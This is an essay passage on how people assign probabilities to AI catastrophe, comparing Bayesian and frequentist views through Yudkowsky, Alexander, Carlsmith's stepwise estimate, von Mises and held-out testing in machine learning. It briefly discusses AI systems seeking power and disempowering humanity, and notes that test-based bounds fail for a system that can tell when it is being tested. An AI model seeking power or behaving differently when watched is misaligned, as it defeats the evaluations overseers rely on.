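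He extends this to spoken probabilities in general. Turning a gut feeling into "one in a thousand" does not mean such things will happen one time in a thousand, because people are not that well calibrated. His rule is "Numbers should come from numbers", which he says is why he writes "maybe" and "probably" where one might expect "40%" or "70%".

Yudkowsky's main example resembles the dispute over AI. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, a speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks discussed the chance that it would destroy the world. Papers had shown in several ways that it could not. The speaker gave a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 that those papers contained an error, and at least 1 in 1,000 that the collider would destroy the world if they did, which multiply to at least one in a million. Yudkowsky objected to the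 figures, not to the argument that the papers might be wrong. He thought the figures lent authority to shaky reasoning and drew attention away from the general question of whether to ban every experiment whose safety is less than certain. He also thought they gave the impression that one more physics paper might settle the matter, when the speaker could have said "1 in 1,000" about any paper.

That last complaint provides a useful test for a p(doom). If a person says 10 per cent, one can ask what research result would lower it to 5. Someone with no answer is probably reporting a general distrust of confident claims, and the number will stay at 10 whatever researchers find.

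The essay is less convincing about what to do instead. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance to 8. People debating general rules for physics experiments must at some point distinguish between these chances, and they can't do that with words like "maybe". Yudkowsky admits that a lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did, but also that he could not make a million statements as secure as "the collider is safe" with only one error. He leaves the inconsistency alone because he thinks changing one of the figures merely to make them agree would be like scribbling on two conflicting maps until they match.

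Yudkowsky allows exceptions. Putting a number on a feeling can expose a mistake such as the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" more likely than A alone, and almost any numerical basis is better than none. But estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have little numerical basis, so by the standard of this essay, most p(doom) figures are the kind he told his readers not to produce. The habit of stating numbers therefore does not follow from the doctrine.

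### What the habit needed besides the theorems

*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* is an essay about effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with the rationalist community and tries to work out how to do the most good. It discusses the gap between Bayesian theory and the habit of stating numbers. A good poker player gains from calculating the odds of an opponent's hand, but someone who has never heard of poker, or of a deck of cards, would do better to ask about the rules first. The arguments for coherence describe an agent who already has a complete list of the ways the world could be. People don't have one, and assigning probabilities takes time they could spend improving the list they have. It also isn't obvious that imitating one feature of an ideal reasoner brings a limited reasoner closer to the ideal. Defenders of the habit therefore have to argue that people's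 lists are already good enough and that the resulting numbers are worth having.

In 2013 Alexander argued that even invented numbers are useful. He had attended a rationality workshop where the instructor asked a student to suppose a 5 per cent chance that his computer would break in a given month. The student refused because he would be making the number up. Alexander sided with the instructor, partly because a listener learns very different things from "1 per cent" and "99 per cent", and partly because people can do arithmetic with an invented number and so catch errors that intuition misses.

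His best example is a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In the standard version, 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80 per cent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), or about 7.8 per cent. Most doctors guess about 80 per cent. A doctor who had forgotten how common the disease is and guessed 3 per cent instead of 1 would get about 20 per cent from the same formula, which is much closer to the right answer than 80.

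Alexander wanted invented models as a second opinion that would at least go wrong in a different way, not as a replacement for judgement. He warned that they can lead a person to give everything to a crazy cult because its promised reward is so large. In the screening example, the doctor guesses only one number, and the detection rate and false-alarm rate come from careful studies.

In 2008, Yudkowsky lacked confidence in people's numbers because he thought they were badly calibrated. Tetlock's forecasting research supplied some of that confidence, with evidence that some people are well calibrated and that training improves calibration. Rationalists took up the research enthusiastically. Alexander began to publish predictions every year, on topics from world events to his own life, and to score them afterwards. People who stated numbers this way could later check them against the results,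 at least for events they would live to see.

In *Bayesian Mindset* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave that name to the practice of writing down one's best-guess probabilities and values and using them to decide. He finds a probability by pricing the same kind of betting ticket as de Finetti, one that pays $100 if the event happens. He certainly would not pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, or sell it for $20, so his probability is between 20 and 80 per cent. If he had to name one figure, 50 would not be "too crazy".

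Karnofsky gives too little attention to his choice of the midpoint. The imaginary trades produced only a range, and nothing in them favours 50 over 35 or 60. They show that he has opinions about self-driving cars, but he supplies the single number himself because the practice requires one. He reasonably presents it as a starting point for research, but a listener who hears only "50 per cent" would not know that.

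Karnofsky acknowledges that the theorems do not require anyone to write the figures down, and that the Sequences devote little space to how to do so. He also warns of "modesty probabilities", where people give 1 or 10 per cent to something they find almost impossible because they do not trust themselves to go lower. This is a problem for surveys of p(doom), where an answer of 10 per cent given out of alarm looks the same as one given out of modesty. He still recommends the practice, as an experiment with real benefits but little evidence behind it so far.

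### Alexander's five arguments

In his 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes five arguments for giving probabilities to events that do not repeat. Masrani and his co-host Ben Chugg replied to all five in a podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They say in the episode that they are not defending frequentism as a philosophy.

Alexander first argues that percentages are convenient. Humans are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but only the galaxy would require new physics. English has too few adverbs to express such differences, whereas percentages offer a hundred steps in an order everyone knows. He replies to critics who complain of false precision that rounding the best forecasters' numbers, for example from 23 per cent to 20, makes their forecasts worse.

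This is a good argument for percentages as a way of speaking, but a finer scale helps only if the speaker's judgement is about as fine. The evidence about 23 and 20 comes from people who forecast many questions and see the results. Chugg and Masrani make the opposite accusation, that Alexander's usage cripples communication. They have a point, because someone told that a machine has a 5 per cent chance of failing will naturally assume that somebody has looked at failure records. A speaker can remove most of the confusion by saying where the number came from.

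Alexander also argues that a probability need not convey how much its author knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose results someone has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you which is which. Heads gets 50 per cent in all three cases, though you know far more about the fair coin. He sees no more harm in this than in answering "no" to both "Do vaccines cause autism?", which many excellent studies have examined, and "Does drinking monkey blood cause autism?", which nobody has studied. Chugg and Masrani call it insane for 50 per cent to mean both "equally likely" and "I have no idea".

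Both sides are partly right. A Bayesian needs only the 50 per cent to make a single bet on the next toss. But suppose you toss each coin ten times and both land heads every time. You still give the known fair coin 50 per cent on the next toss. If you began by thinking every possible bias of the other coin equally likely, you now give it 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Jaynes, in his textbook, describes the difference with a second distribution, narrow for the fair coin and wide for the unknown one, which shows how far new evidence should move the probability. Alexander dismisses such "meta-probabilities" as ill-defined outside toy problems. For AI, you can get much of the same information without them by asking someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent what their number would become if, say, the next three generations of models behaved well in every test. Someone who answers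 19 has a very different opinion from someone who answers 5, even though both started at 20.

Alexander's strongest argument is about expert forecasters. Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests, might tell a client that a president has a 17 per cent chance of being impeached. That figure has properties that a random number lacks. Events to which the team gives 17 per cent happen about 17 per cent of the time, other good forecasters would give a similar figure, and it rises and falls sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on such figures would also make more money over the years than one who didn't. Alexander says that a number with all these properties may as well be called the chance of impeachment.

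He then applies the same treatment to his own 20 per cent for AI destroying humanity, but the support for it is weaker than for impeachment. No trader can profit over the years from forecasts of extinction, and good forecasters disagree widely. Calibration is also less reassuring than it seems, because a forecaster can be calibrated overall (a marginal guarantee) without being calibrated on each kind of event (a conditional guarantee). Chugg and Masrani also discuss this difference. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to 900 political events, of which 198 happen, and to 100 technological ones, of which 2 happen. Exactly 200 of the 1,000 events occur, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, but the forecasts for technology are ten times too high. According to *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, trust in short-term forecasts would carry over to distant ones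 if we understood why the forecasters succeed and had some reason to think that the distant events work in similar ways. Its author finds neither condition met for forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive.

Alexander answers the charge that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning by saying that a probability is what reasoning produces. He compares mentioning that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming, since both point to reasons that one can read. The two statements are similar in form, but climatologists carry weight largely because they agree, and AI researchers do not. Chugg and Masrani also quote the forecaster Michael Story, who reports that Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, found explanations of how the pandemic worked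 more useful than forecasts. A minister who hears "20 per cent" still doesn't know what to do about it. But one can give both the number and the explanation, and Alexander nowhere suggests leaving out the explanation.

Finally, he answers people who accept numbers for impeachments and Mars landings but think AI is too poorly understood for them. He agrees that one should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but says a probability is still the best way to state a lightly held opinion. He claims that even a person with "zero knowledge" of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent.

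### Does knowing nothing mean 50 per cent?

The claim relies on what the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference, that mutually exclusive possibilities should get the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. Each of n possibilities gets 1/n, so the probability you assign depends on how you divide the outcomes.

Suppose each possible outcome gets equal probability. If the outcomes are "AI destroys humanity" and "AI does not", destruction gets 1/2. If they are "AI destroys humanity", "AI leaves humans alive but powerless" and "humans stay in charge", it gets 1/3. If they are "AI destroys humanity by accident", "someone uses AI to destroy humanity on purpose" and "humanity survives", it gets 2/3. A person with no knowledge has no grounds for choosing between these lists. The fact that "Will AI destroy humanity?" is a yes-or-no question doesn't justify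 choosing the first list, because every other item on every list can also be put as a yes-or-no question, including whether humans will end up alive but powerless.

The problem is worse for continuous quantities. Suppose you know nothing about the chance of extinction over the next 75 years, and so treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average is 50 per cent. But you could just as well treat every value of the chance in a single year, h, as equally likely, and assume that h stays the same from year to year. The probability of surviving all 75 years is then the average of (1 − h)⁷⁵ over all values of h from 0 to 1, which is 1/76. The probability of extinction has risen from 50 to almost 99 per cent without any new information.

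Jaynes knew about such puzzles and thought that symmetries could often solve them. If a problem stays the same when you relabel or rescale its parts, the answer must stay the same too, and sometimes only one answer does. This also explains why Alexander's unknown process gets 50 per cent. Somebody attached the labels "heads" and "tails" without telling you which was which. Even if you knew that one result had a 90 per cent chance, heads would get half of 90 plus half of 10, which is 50. This answer depends on the symmetry of the labels, and survival and extinction have no such symmetry.

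Alexander has a good answer to people who find 50 per cent ridiculous. He says it seems so to them because they know that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that the world has lasted a very long time. But then nobody has "zero knowledge", and perhaps nobody could have it and still understand the question. Alexander's own reasoning doesn't use 50 per cent either. He starts low because of the record of past technologies, then moves up because AI is more worrying than a technology such as a new way of cracking walnuts. Rejecting the claim that total ignorance implies 50 per cent therefore doesn't undermine his 20 per cent, which depends on how large an increase was justified.

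### How to build a p(doom)

Some people base their p(doom) on an overall impression, while others break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. The best-known example of the second method is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity would permanently lose control of its future to AI systems that seek power. In the table, each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened. The last two columns shift every probability by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

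| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans and have advanced abilities | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
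| This continues until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

This method lets critics point to the step they think is wrong. Someone who thinks safety will be easy can replace the 40 per cent in the third row with 10 per cent and get about 1.3 per cent. Carlsmith can then argue with them about engineering instead of about doom in general. The method also gives other people a dated figure to compare with their own. Rose Hadshar, in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, places Carlsmith's estimate beside those from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks.

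But ten points is a small error for guesses of this kind, and the results in the bottom row differ by a factor of eight. That range assumes all six errors are in the same direction. If each factor were typically off by ten points but the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the product would usually fall between about 3 and 8 per cent. The errors are probably not independent, because a person who is pessimistic about one step is likely to be pessimistic about the others. Carlsmith reported in 2022 that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Raising each of the first five factors by six to twelve points is enough to double the original figure.

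The choice of steps also affects the result. People hesitate to say 99 per cent about any single step, so a longer chain tends to give a smaller product. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. A chain can also estimate the chance of survival instead of catastrophe. Survival might require that researchers find a way to make AI safe, that every developer adopts it, that nobody misuses it and that governments keep order. If each step gets 80 per cent given the ones before, the chance of survival is 41 per cent and that of catastrophe is 59 per cent. A perfectly coherent person would get the same answer from either chain, but real people often do not, and comparing the two results is more informative than looking at either alone.

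By the standard "Numbers should come from numbers", Carlsmith's calculation is a better version of the collider calculation. He gives reasons for all six factors, but each is a judgement, whereas Alexander's doctor had to guess only one of three numbers.

### Forecasting as a community practice

Theorems and essays explain why a person might start to state numbers, but they explain less well why a whole community does. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) helps here because it examines how people concerned with AI safety develop and maintain a shared way of producing knowledge. It covers four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography, a study based on observing a group's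 practices.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that forecasting and the other activities reinforce one another, so the practices that produce knowledge also hold the community together. On this account, newcomers can acquire the habit without Cox's theorem, by reading forums where others give probabilities and finding that people expect a number from anyone who takes the question seriously. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the study also found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and it warned of a possible monoculture.

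The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can discuss. This critical setting is relevant when reading the study's warnings, but it is no reason to doubt the study's description. A more serious limit is that the researchers studied one community in depth and did not compare it with others, so their evidence cannot separate the influence of Bayesian ideas from that of friends, employers and forecasting websites.

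If the community is a monoculture, its numbers deserve less trust. Alexander defends averaging many people's probabilities because the wisdom of crowds works well, but averaging works by cancelling errors that people make independently. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they have all read the same essays, their average is only about as accurate as that of two forecasters whose errors are independent.

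## Why does a one-off event have no probability for a frequentist?

A frequentist would object to the first factor in Carlsmith's calculation, a 65 per cent chance that people will be able to build a certain kind of AI by 2070, because Carlsmith has not named the series of cases of which this is 65 per cent.

The English logician John Venn defended this view in the nineteenth century against mathematicians who treated probability as a measure of belief. He pointed out that people's beliefs do not follow frequencies. For example, people buy lottery tickets even though they know that the players as a group will lose. Saying that people ought to believe more accurately requires a standard of accuracy, and for Venn the only available standard was how often such things happen. He concluded that the theory should start from the frequencies and leave belief to psychology.

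### Von Mises's collectives

The exact form of the doctrine comes from von Mises, whose 1941 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* summarises work he had begun in 1919. He regarded probability theory, like geometry and mechanics, as a mathematical description of something observable. It describes repeated events, such as those in games of chance or deaths in a large population. Its basic object is the collective (*Kollektiv* in German), an endless sequence of observations that meets two conditions.

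The first condition is that the relative frequency of each result approaches a limit. If a result A occurs n_A times in the first n observations, its probability is the limit of n_A/n as n grows.

The second condition is randomness. In a collective, the limiting frequencies stay the same under any rule that selects members of the sequence by looking only at earlier results. Von Mises called such a rule a place selection. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... fails this condition. Each digit has a limiting frequency of one half, but a gambler who bet on 1 after every 0 would always win. The condition puts into mathematical form the experience that gambling systems do not work. It also implies that if 1 has probability p, two 1s in a row have probability p², whereas in the alternating sequence they never occur.

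Critics doubted that any sequence could satisfy the second condition, because some conceivable rule will happen to pick out only the 1s. Von Mises cites proofs by Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland that suitable sequences exist for any list of rules that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Others objected that real sequences always end. He answered that geometry uses infinite lines even though every real line ends.

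Frequentists define probability as a frequency in a sequence of cases, so a single case has none. Take a large group of healthy 40-year-old men and write 1 for each who reaches 41 and 0 for each who does not. The frequency of 1s describes the whole sequence. Von Mises insisted that an event has a probability only as a member of a well-defined sequence, which he called a collective. The same man may belong to several collectives with different frequencies. The same event then has several probabilities, which von Mises did not see as a contradiction. Yap (2022), in a paper on teaching statistics, recommends von Mises's maxim "first the collective, then the probability" and adds that no sensible collective can include a unique event.

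Von Mises's example of a question outside his theory was whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth. He did not mind people calling an answer "probable". He thought this everyday use was as harmless as saying "I have no energy", even though physicists define energy precisely. By his standard, it is acceptable to say "AI will probably not kill us", but putting the risk at 20 per cent presents it as a measurement.

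Reasoning cannot supply the measurement either. *The Limits of Numerical Probability* quotes von Mises as writing that in a problem of the probability calculus "the data as well as the results are probabilities". Calculation derives new frequencies from known ones. Carlsmith started from six judgements, so on this view his result is also a judgement.

According to a Mathematical Association of America review of von Mises's book, his main rivals in his own day were people who defined probability by counting equally likely outcomes, rather than Bayesians. If you toss two coins and list the outcomes as no heads, one head and two heads, that method gives each a probability of a third. With real coins, they occur about a quarter, a half and a quarter of the time. Counting the results of repeated tosses shows which list of outcomes to use, which is a real advantage of frequentism over the principle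 of indifference. But it doesn't help in choosing a list of outcomes for AI, because there are no repeated trials to count.

### What is random in a statistical test?

Neyman and Pearson applied the same idea to scientific inference. In a 1933 paper, they looked for rules that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run, since they did not expect a test to show whether a particular hypothesis was true. A rule can fail by rejecting a true hypothesis (a type I error) or by keeping a false one (a type II error). Neyman and Pearson limited the rate of type I errors, often to 5 per cent, and then chose the rule with the lowest possible rate of type II errors.

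The researcher who treats 100 patients might test the hypothesis that the treatment cures 60 per cent of people, and reject it if at least 69 of the 100 recover. If the hypothesis is true, the researcher will wrongly reject it in about 4 per cent of such experiments. If the treatment really cures 70 per cent, the researcher will wrongly keep the hypothesis in about 37 per cent of them. Both figures describe how often the rule fails over many experiments. Because only the data vary from one experiment to the next, and not the hypothesis, the method does not produce a probability that the cure rate is 60 per cent.

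A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. With 70 recoveries it is about 2.5 per cent. The probability that the hypothesis is true also depends on what proportion of tested treatments fit it, so the p-value does not give a 2.5 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true, as many people think. Suppose that of every 100 treatments tested, 90 cure 60 per cent of patients and 10 cure 70 per cent. The rule will reject the hypothesis for about 3.6 of the 90 and 6.3 of the 10, so about 36 per cent of all rejections will be mistaken. If the two kinds of treatment were equally common, about 6 per cent of rejections would be mistaken, although the type I error rate is 4 per cent in both cases.

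A frequentist can accept this calculation because the treatments form a series and their shares are frequencies. But "AI will destroy humanity before 2100" does not come from a group of similar hypotheses of which a known share are true.

This also explains why frequentists care about the plans of Yudkowsky's second researcher, who continued until the data looked good. Someone who checks the p-value after every patient and stops as soon as it falls below 5 per cent will reject true hypotheses much more than 5 per cent of the time. With unlimited patients, they are certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. The frequentist's figure measures how often people who follow a plan will wrongly reject a hypothesis, and that happens more often under this plan than when they stop at 100 patients.

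Confidence intervals, which Neyman developed, work in a similar way. For each possible value of an unknown quantity θ, the statistician chooses a range that would contain the result 90 per cent of the time. After seeing the actual result x, the statistician reports every value of θ whose range includes x. Whatever the true value of θ, x falls within that value's range in 90 per cent of experiments, so the reported interval contains θ equally often. The ends of the interval are random because they depend on x.

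An example in von Mises shows why one cannot simply apply the 90 per cent to a particular interval. Someone hides a number θ between 0 and 1, then draws x at random between 0 and θ. In 90 per cent of draws x will be more than a tenth of θ, so the statement "θ is between x and 10x" will be right 90 per cent of the time. But if x is 0.3, the statement is that θ lies between 0.3 and 3, which is certain, because θ cannot be below x or above 1. A person who was only 90 per cent confident in it would be ignoring what they already know. The method makes all its mistakes when x is below 0.1.

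In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on LessWrong, the defender of frequentism describes it as taking an algorithm that turns data into an answer and studying its guarantees. His opponent complains that if you ask ordinary scientists what a p-value or a confidence interval is, they will probably describe the Bayesian equivalent. The defender admits that the probability of a hypothesis given the data is "what we all love", and regrets that it requires a prior.

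Von Mises accepted Bayes' theorem wherever the prior is itself a frequency. He disagreed with subjective Bayesians about where a prior may come from. He showed that with many observations the theorem gives nearly the same answers as confidence intervals, and he called some statisticians' aggressive attitude towards it unfounded.

### Two series for AI

Someone who wants a frequentist probability for AI catastrophe can try to place it in a series of similar events. But an event can belong to several series with different frequencies, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Venn imagined that nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, and that nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics apply to a consumptive Englishman, and they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. One could collect figures for consumptive Englishmen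 instead, but each further detail makes the class smaller, and frequencies from a class with only a few members are unreliable.

Alexander gives an example for AI in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. None of the roughly 100 major inventions since agriculture killed humanity. But in about a dozen cases a more intelligent species succeeded another, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and each time it wiped out its predecessor. Advanced AI would be both a major invention and, in a sense, a more intelligent successor.

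One can calculate what each series implies. Suppose every invention has the same chance p of killing everyone, independently of the others. The probability that none of n inventions does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this is still at least 5 per cent is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3 per cent for n = 100. This is a one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound, meaning that a person who always calculated bounds this way would set them too low at most 5 per cent of the time. If instead all n cases were fatal, the probability of that is pⁿ, and the lower bound is

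p = 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 78 per cent for n = 12.

A Bayesian can put the same data into the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived by treating every possible value of p as equally likely beforehand. After s occurrences in n trials, the probability of an occurrence on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This rule gave 11/12 for the coin of unknown bias after ten heads.

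| | Major inventions | More intelligent successor species |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 12 |
| Fatal cases | 0 | 12 |
| 95% confidence bound | At most 3% | At least 78% |
| Laplace's rule | 1% | 93% |

Switching from a frequentist to a Bayesian method changes each figure by at most 15 percentage points, while using a different series changes it by at least 75. Sampling error does not explain the gap between series either, because the lower bound would still be about 66 per cent if one of the 12 predecessors had survived.

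Alexander offered these premises as an illustration, and all of them are disputable. *Homo habilis* did not build *Homo erectus*, and the two seem to have lived at the same time for several hundred thousand years. Most species die out eventually, whether or not a more intelligent one appears. What counts as a major invention is arbitrary, and most inventions on any list could not have killed everyone. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so any list people make will show zero such inventions.

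Rationalists call this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis". Alexander says that anyone who uses a base rate has to argue that it is better than the others, which is no easier than any other way of thinking about the question. At the time he put the chance of extinction at 33 per cent. He doesn't say that he combined the two series, but with Laplace's figures, giving the species about 35 per cent of the weight and the inventions the rest produces that number. Giving the species about 21 per cent produces his later estimate of 20 per cent. No data in either series favours one weight over the other.

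Narayanan and Kapoor use the reference class problem to criticize p(doom) figures, but Hájek argued in a 2007 paper that the problem does not affect only frequentists. A subjective Bayesian can avoid it by accepting any coherent credence, but then cannot advise someone who asks what to believe about AI. A Bayesian who adds that credences should reflect known frequencies has to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replying to a proposal that doctors treat probabilities as credences about individual patients. Doctors who do this still have to decide which facts about the patient should count.

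Hájek suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. Extinction then has one probability given that AI is a typical major invention and another given that it is a typical successor species, and the two do not conflict. This view is consistent and close to what von Mises said about the 40-year-old man, but a person who has to decide about AI still needs to know which condition to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem when statisticians predict many individual outcomes at once, though the tools cannot solve it for one individual. An insurer can compare ways of grouping drivers by checking which grouping best predicts next year's accidents. Nobody can check in the same way whether to group AI with inventions or with species, because the outcome that would decide between them is the one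 in dispute.

### Is frequency a good account of probability?

Frequentists also have trouble with seemingly easy cases, such as coin tosses. If a probability is the frequency of an outcome in the trials that actually took place, a coin tossed three times and then melted had a probability of heads of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it cannot have been fair. Hájek published fifteen arguments against this version of frequentism, and later fifteen more against the version that defines probability by what would happen in an endless series of trials.

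Appealing to an endless series of tosses raises its own problems. No finite number of tosses logically rules out any limit for the frequency of heads. The limit also depends on the order of the results. If heads and tails alternate forever, the frequency of heads approaches one half. If you rearrange the same results so that two heads come before each tail, which is possible because neither ever runs out, it approaches two thirds. Nobody will ever toss a coin infinitely many times, so it is also unclear what makes a claim about the limit true.

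*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* replies to Hájek by treating hypothetical frequencies as approximations, much as von Mises compared them with the lines of geometry. That seems a fair defence for dice, because the endless series approximates long series of real throws. For AI, the endless series would have to be something like the history of the world repeated from today. If every detail were the same each time and the laws of physics left nothing to chance, every run would end the same way and the frequency of catastrophe would be 0 or 1. If details varied, someone would have to choose which ones and by how much, and the frequency would depend on that choice.

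A more basic objection is that every event is unique under some description. The next toss of a coin is the only one this person will make with this coin at this moment. An AI catastrophe, meanwhile, can be described as one of many failures of new technology. Whether an event is "one-off" therefore depends partly on how it is described, and a frequentist who accepts a probability for the toss but not for the catastrophe has judged which differences matter.

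But the judgement about coins has better support. People have tossed coins on different days and with different hands, and the frequencies stayed the same, which is evidence that those differences don't matter. There is no such evidence about whether it matters that AI can plan and earlier inventions could not. The frequentist can therefore still distinguish the two cases, but only by degree.

### Popper's propensities

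Popper had been a frequentist, but he wanted probabilities for single events, particularly in quantum physics. In the 1950s he proposed that a probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result. In one argument, he imagined a very long series of throws of a loaded die that shows six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still a quarter. Yet the probability of a six on each throw of the fair die is surely one sixth, though there are too few of these throws to have a limiting frequency of their own. Popper concluded that the probability comes from the set-up that produces each throw. On this view, even a single throw has a probability, and repeated throws provide evidence of it.

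If this is right, there may be a correct value for the chance that AI destroys humanity, and Alexander's 20 per cent may be too high or too low. But it is hard to say what the set-up consists of. If it is a list of conditions that could occur again, such as "a society develops machines more intelligent than itself", someone must choose which conditions to include, which raises the reference class problem again. If it is the complete state of the world today, it will never recur, so nobody can measure its tendencies. That state also changes whenever a government passes a law or a company releases a model, so a propensity from last year may be out of date.

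Propensities also fail to match some ordinary probabilities, as the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out. In the screening example, a woman with a positive result had a 7.8 per cent probability of cancer. Cancer tends to cause positive results, not the other way round, so the 7.8 per cent is not a propensity of that kind.

Popper's view therefore gives single-case probabilities a meaning, but does little to justify any particular number. We learn the propensities of dice from frequencies. Without frequencies, we would need a well-tested theory of the set-up, such as physicists have for radioactive atoms, and nobody has one for the development of AI.

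### What can a frequentist still say about AI catastrophe?

A frequentist who refuses to give a probability can still state a bound and the condition under which it holds. For example, if advanced AI is comparable to a random draw from the list of major inventions, its chance of killing everyone is at most about 3 per cent. Others can then dispute the condition, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

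Bounds are more useful for parts of the problem that do repeat. If an AI system completes 300 independent tests without a dangerous failure, the formula above gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate per test. The bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests, as is also true of results from held-out test sets in machine learning. It would be of little use for a system that can tell when people are testing it.

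A frequentist can also test theories of AI risk that predict repeatable events. Suppose a theory implies that AI accidents killing at least a thousand people will occur at random, on average once every two years. The probability of ten years without one would then be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. If ten such years passed, a frequentist would reject the theory at the usual 5 per cent level, without relying on anyone's prior. This would remove one argument for expecting extinction. It would not make extinction improbable, because another theory might predict no small accidents and then a very large one.

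A frequentist can also discuss a one-off event without giving it a probability. Von Mises's doctrine doesn't prevent anyone from saying that a catastrophe is possible, explaining how it might happen, or calling one account of it more plausible than another. Such claims need supporting reasons, like those historians give when they argue that Napoleon existed.

A frequentist cannot treat a missing probability as a low one. Alexander accuses Cowen of something close to this in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of such a large change, that extinction is a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and that we should go ahead. Alexander asks whether "distant" means 33 per cent, 1 per cent or something else, and imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Because there is no series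 of earlier starships, a frequentist would have no probability that this one is dangerous or that it is harmless, and so could not cite a low probability of danger as a reason to ignore it.

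## What does training in machine learning teach about probability?

Students of machine learning can come to distrust Alexander's 20 per cent without reading von Mises. They spend much of their training fitting models to examples and then counting the models' mistakes on other examples. A forecast of human extinction can't be tested this way because there are no other examples.

### Counting mistakes on held-out data

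Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of going home, and has records of n past patients. For patient i, xᵢ is what the hospital knew when the patient left, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. A model turns each x into a prediction f(x), and a loss function L sets a penalty for the gap between prediction and result. Training is a search for the version of the model with the lowest average loss on the sample,

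(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" here means the expected loss on new cases, and training uses the average loss over the sample as a substitute for it. This meaning of "risk" is unrelated to Knight's.

Such a model usually outputs a probability q that the patient will return. Training commonly applies a penalty of −ln q if the patient returns and −ln(1 − q) otherwise. If 20 per cent of patients with a certain record return, their average penalty is 0.545 when q is 0.1, 0.500 when q is 0.2 and 0.693 when q is 0.5. The average penalty is lowest at 0.2, so training moves the predictions towards the frequency. Students therefore handle probabilities for single cases all the time, but they learn to expect the procedure behind each one to have a track record on other cases.

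A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its examples, so the student sets some records aside as a test set. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound in 1963 that shows how far to trust the result. Let e be the model's true error rate and ê the share of mistakes it makes on n test cases. If the cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones, then

P(|ê − e| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

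Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

| Test cases | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 136 |

An error rate has to lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so a margin of 136 points excludes nothing.

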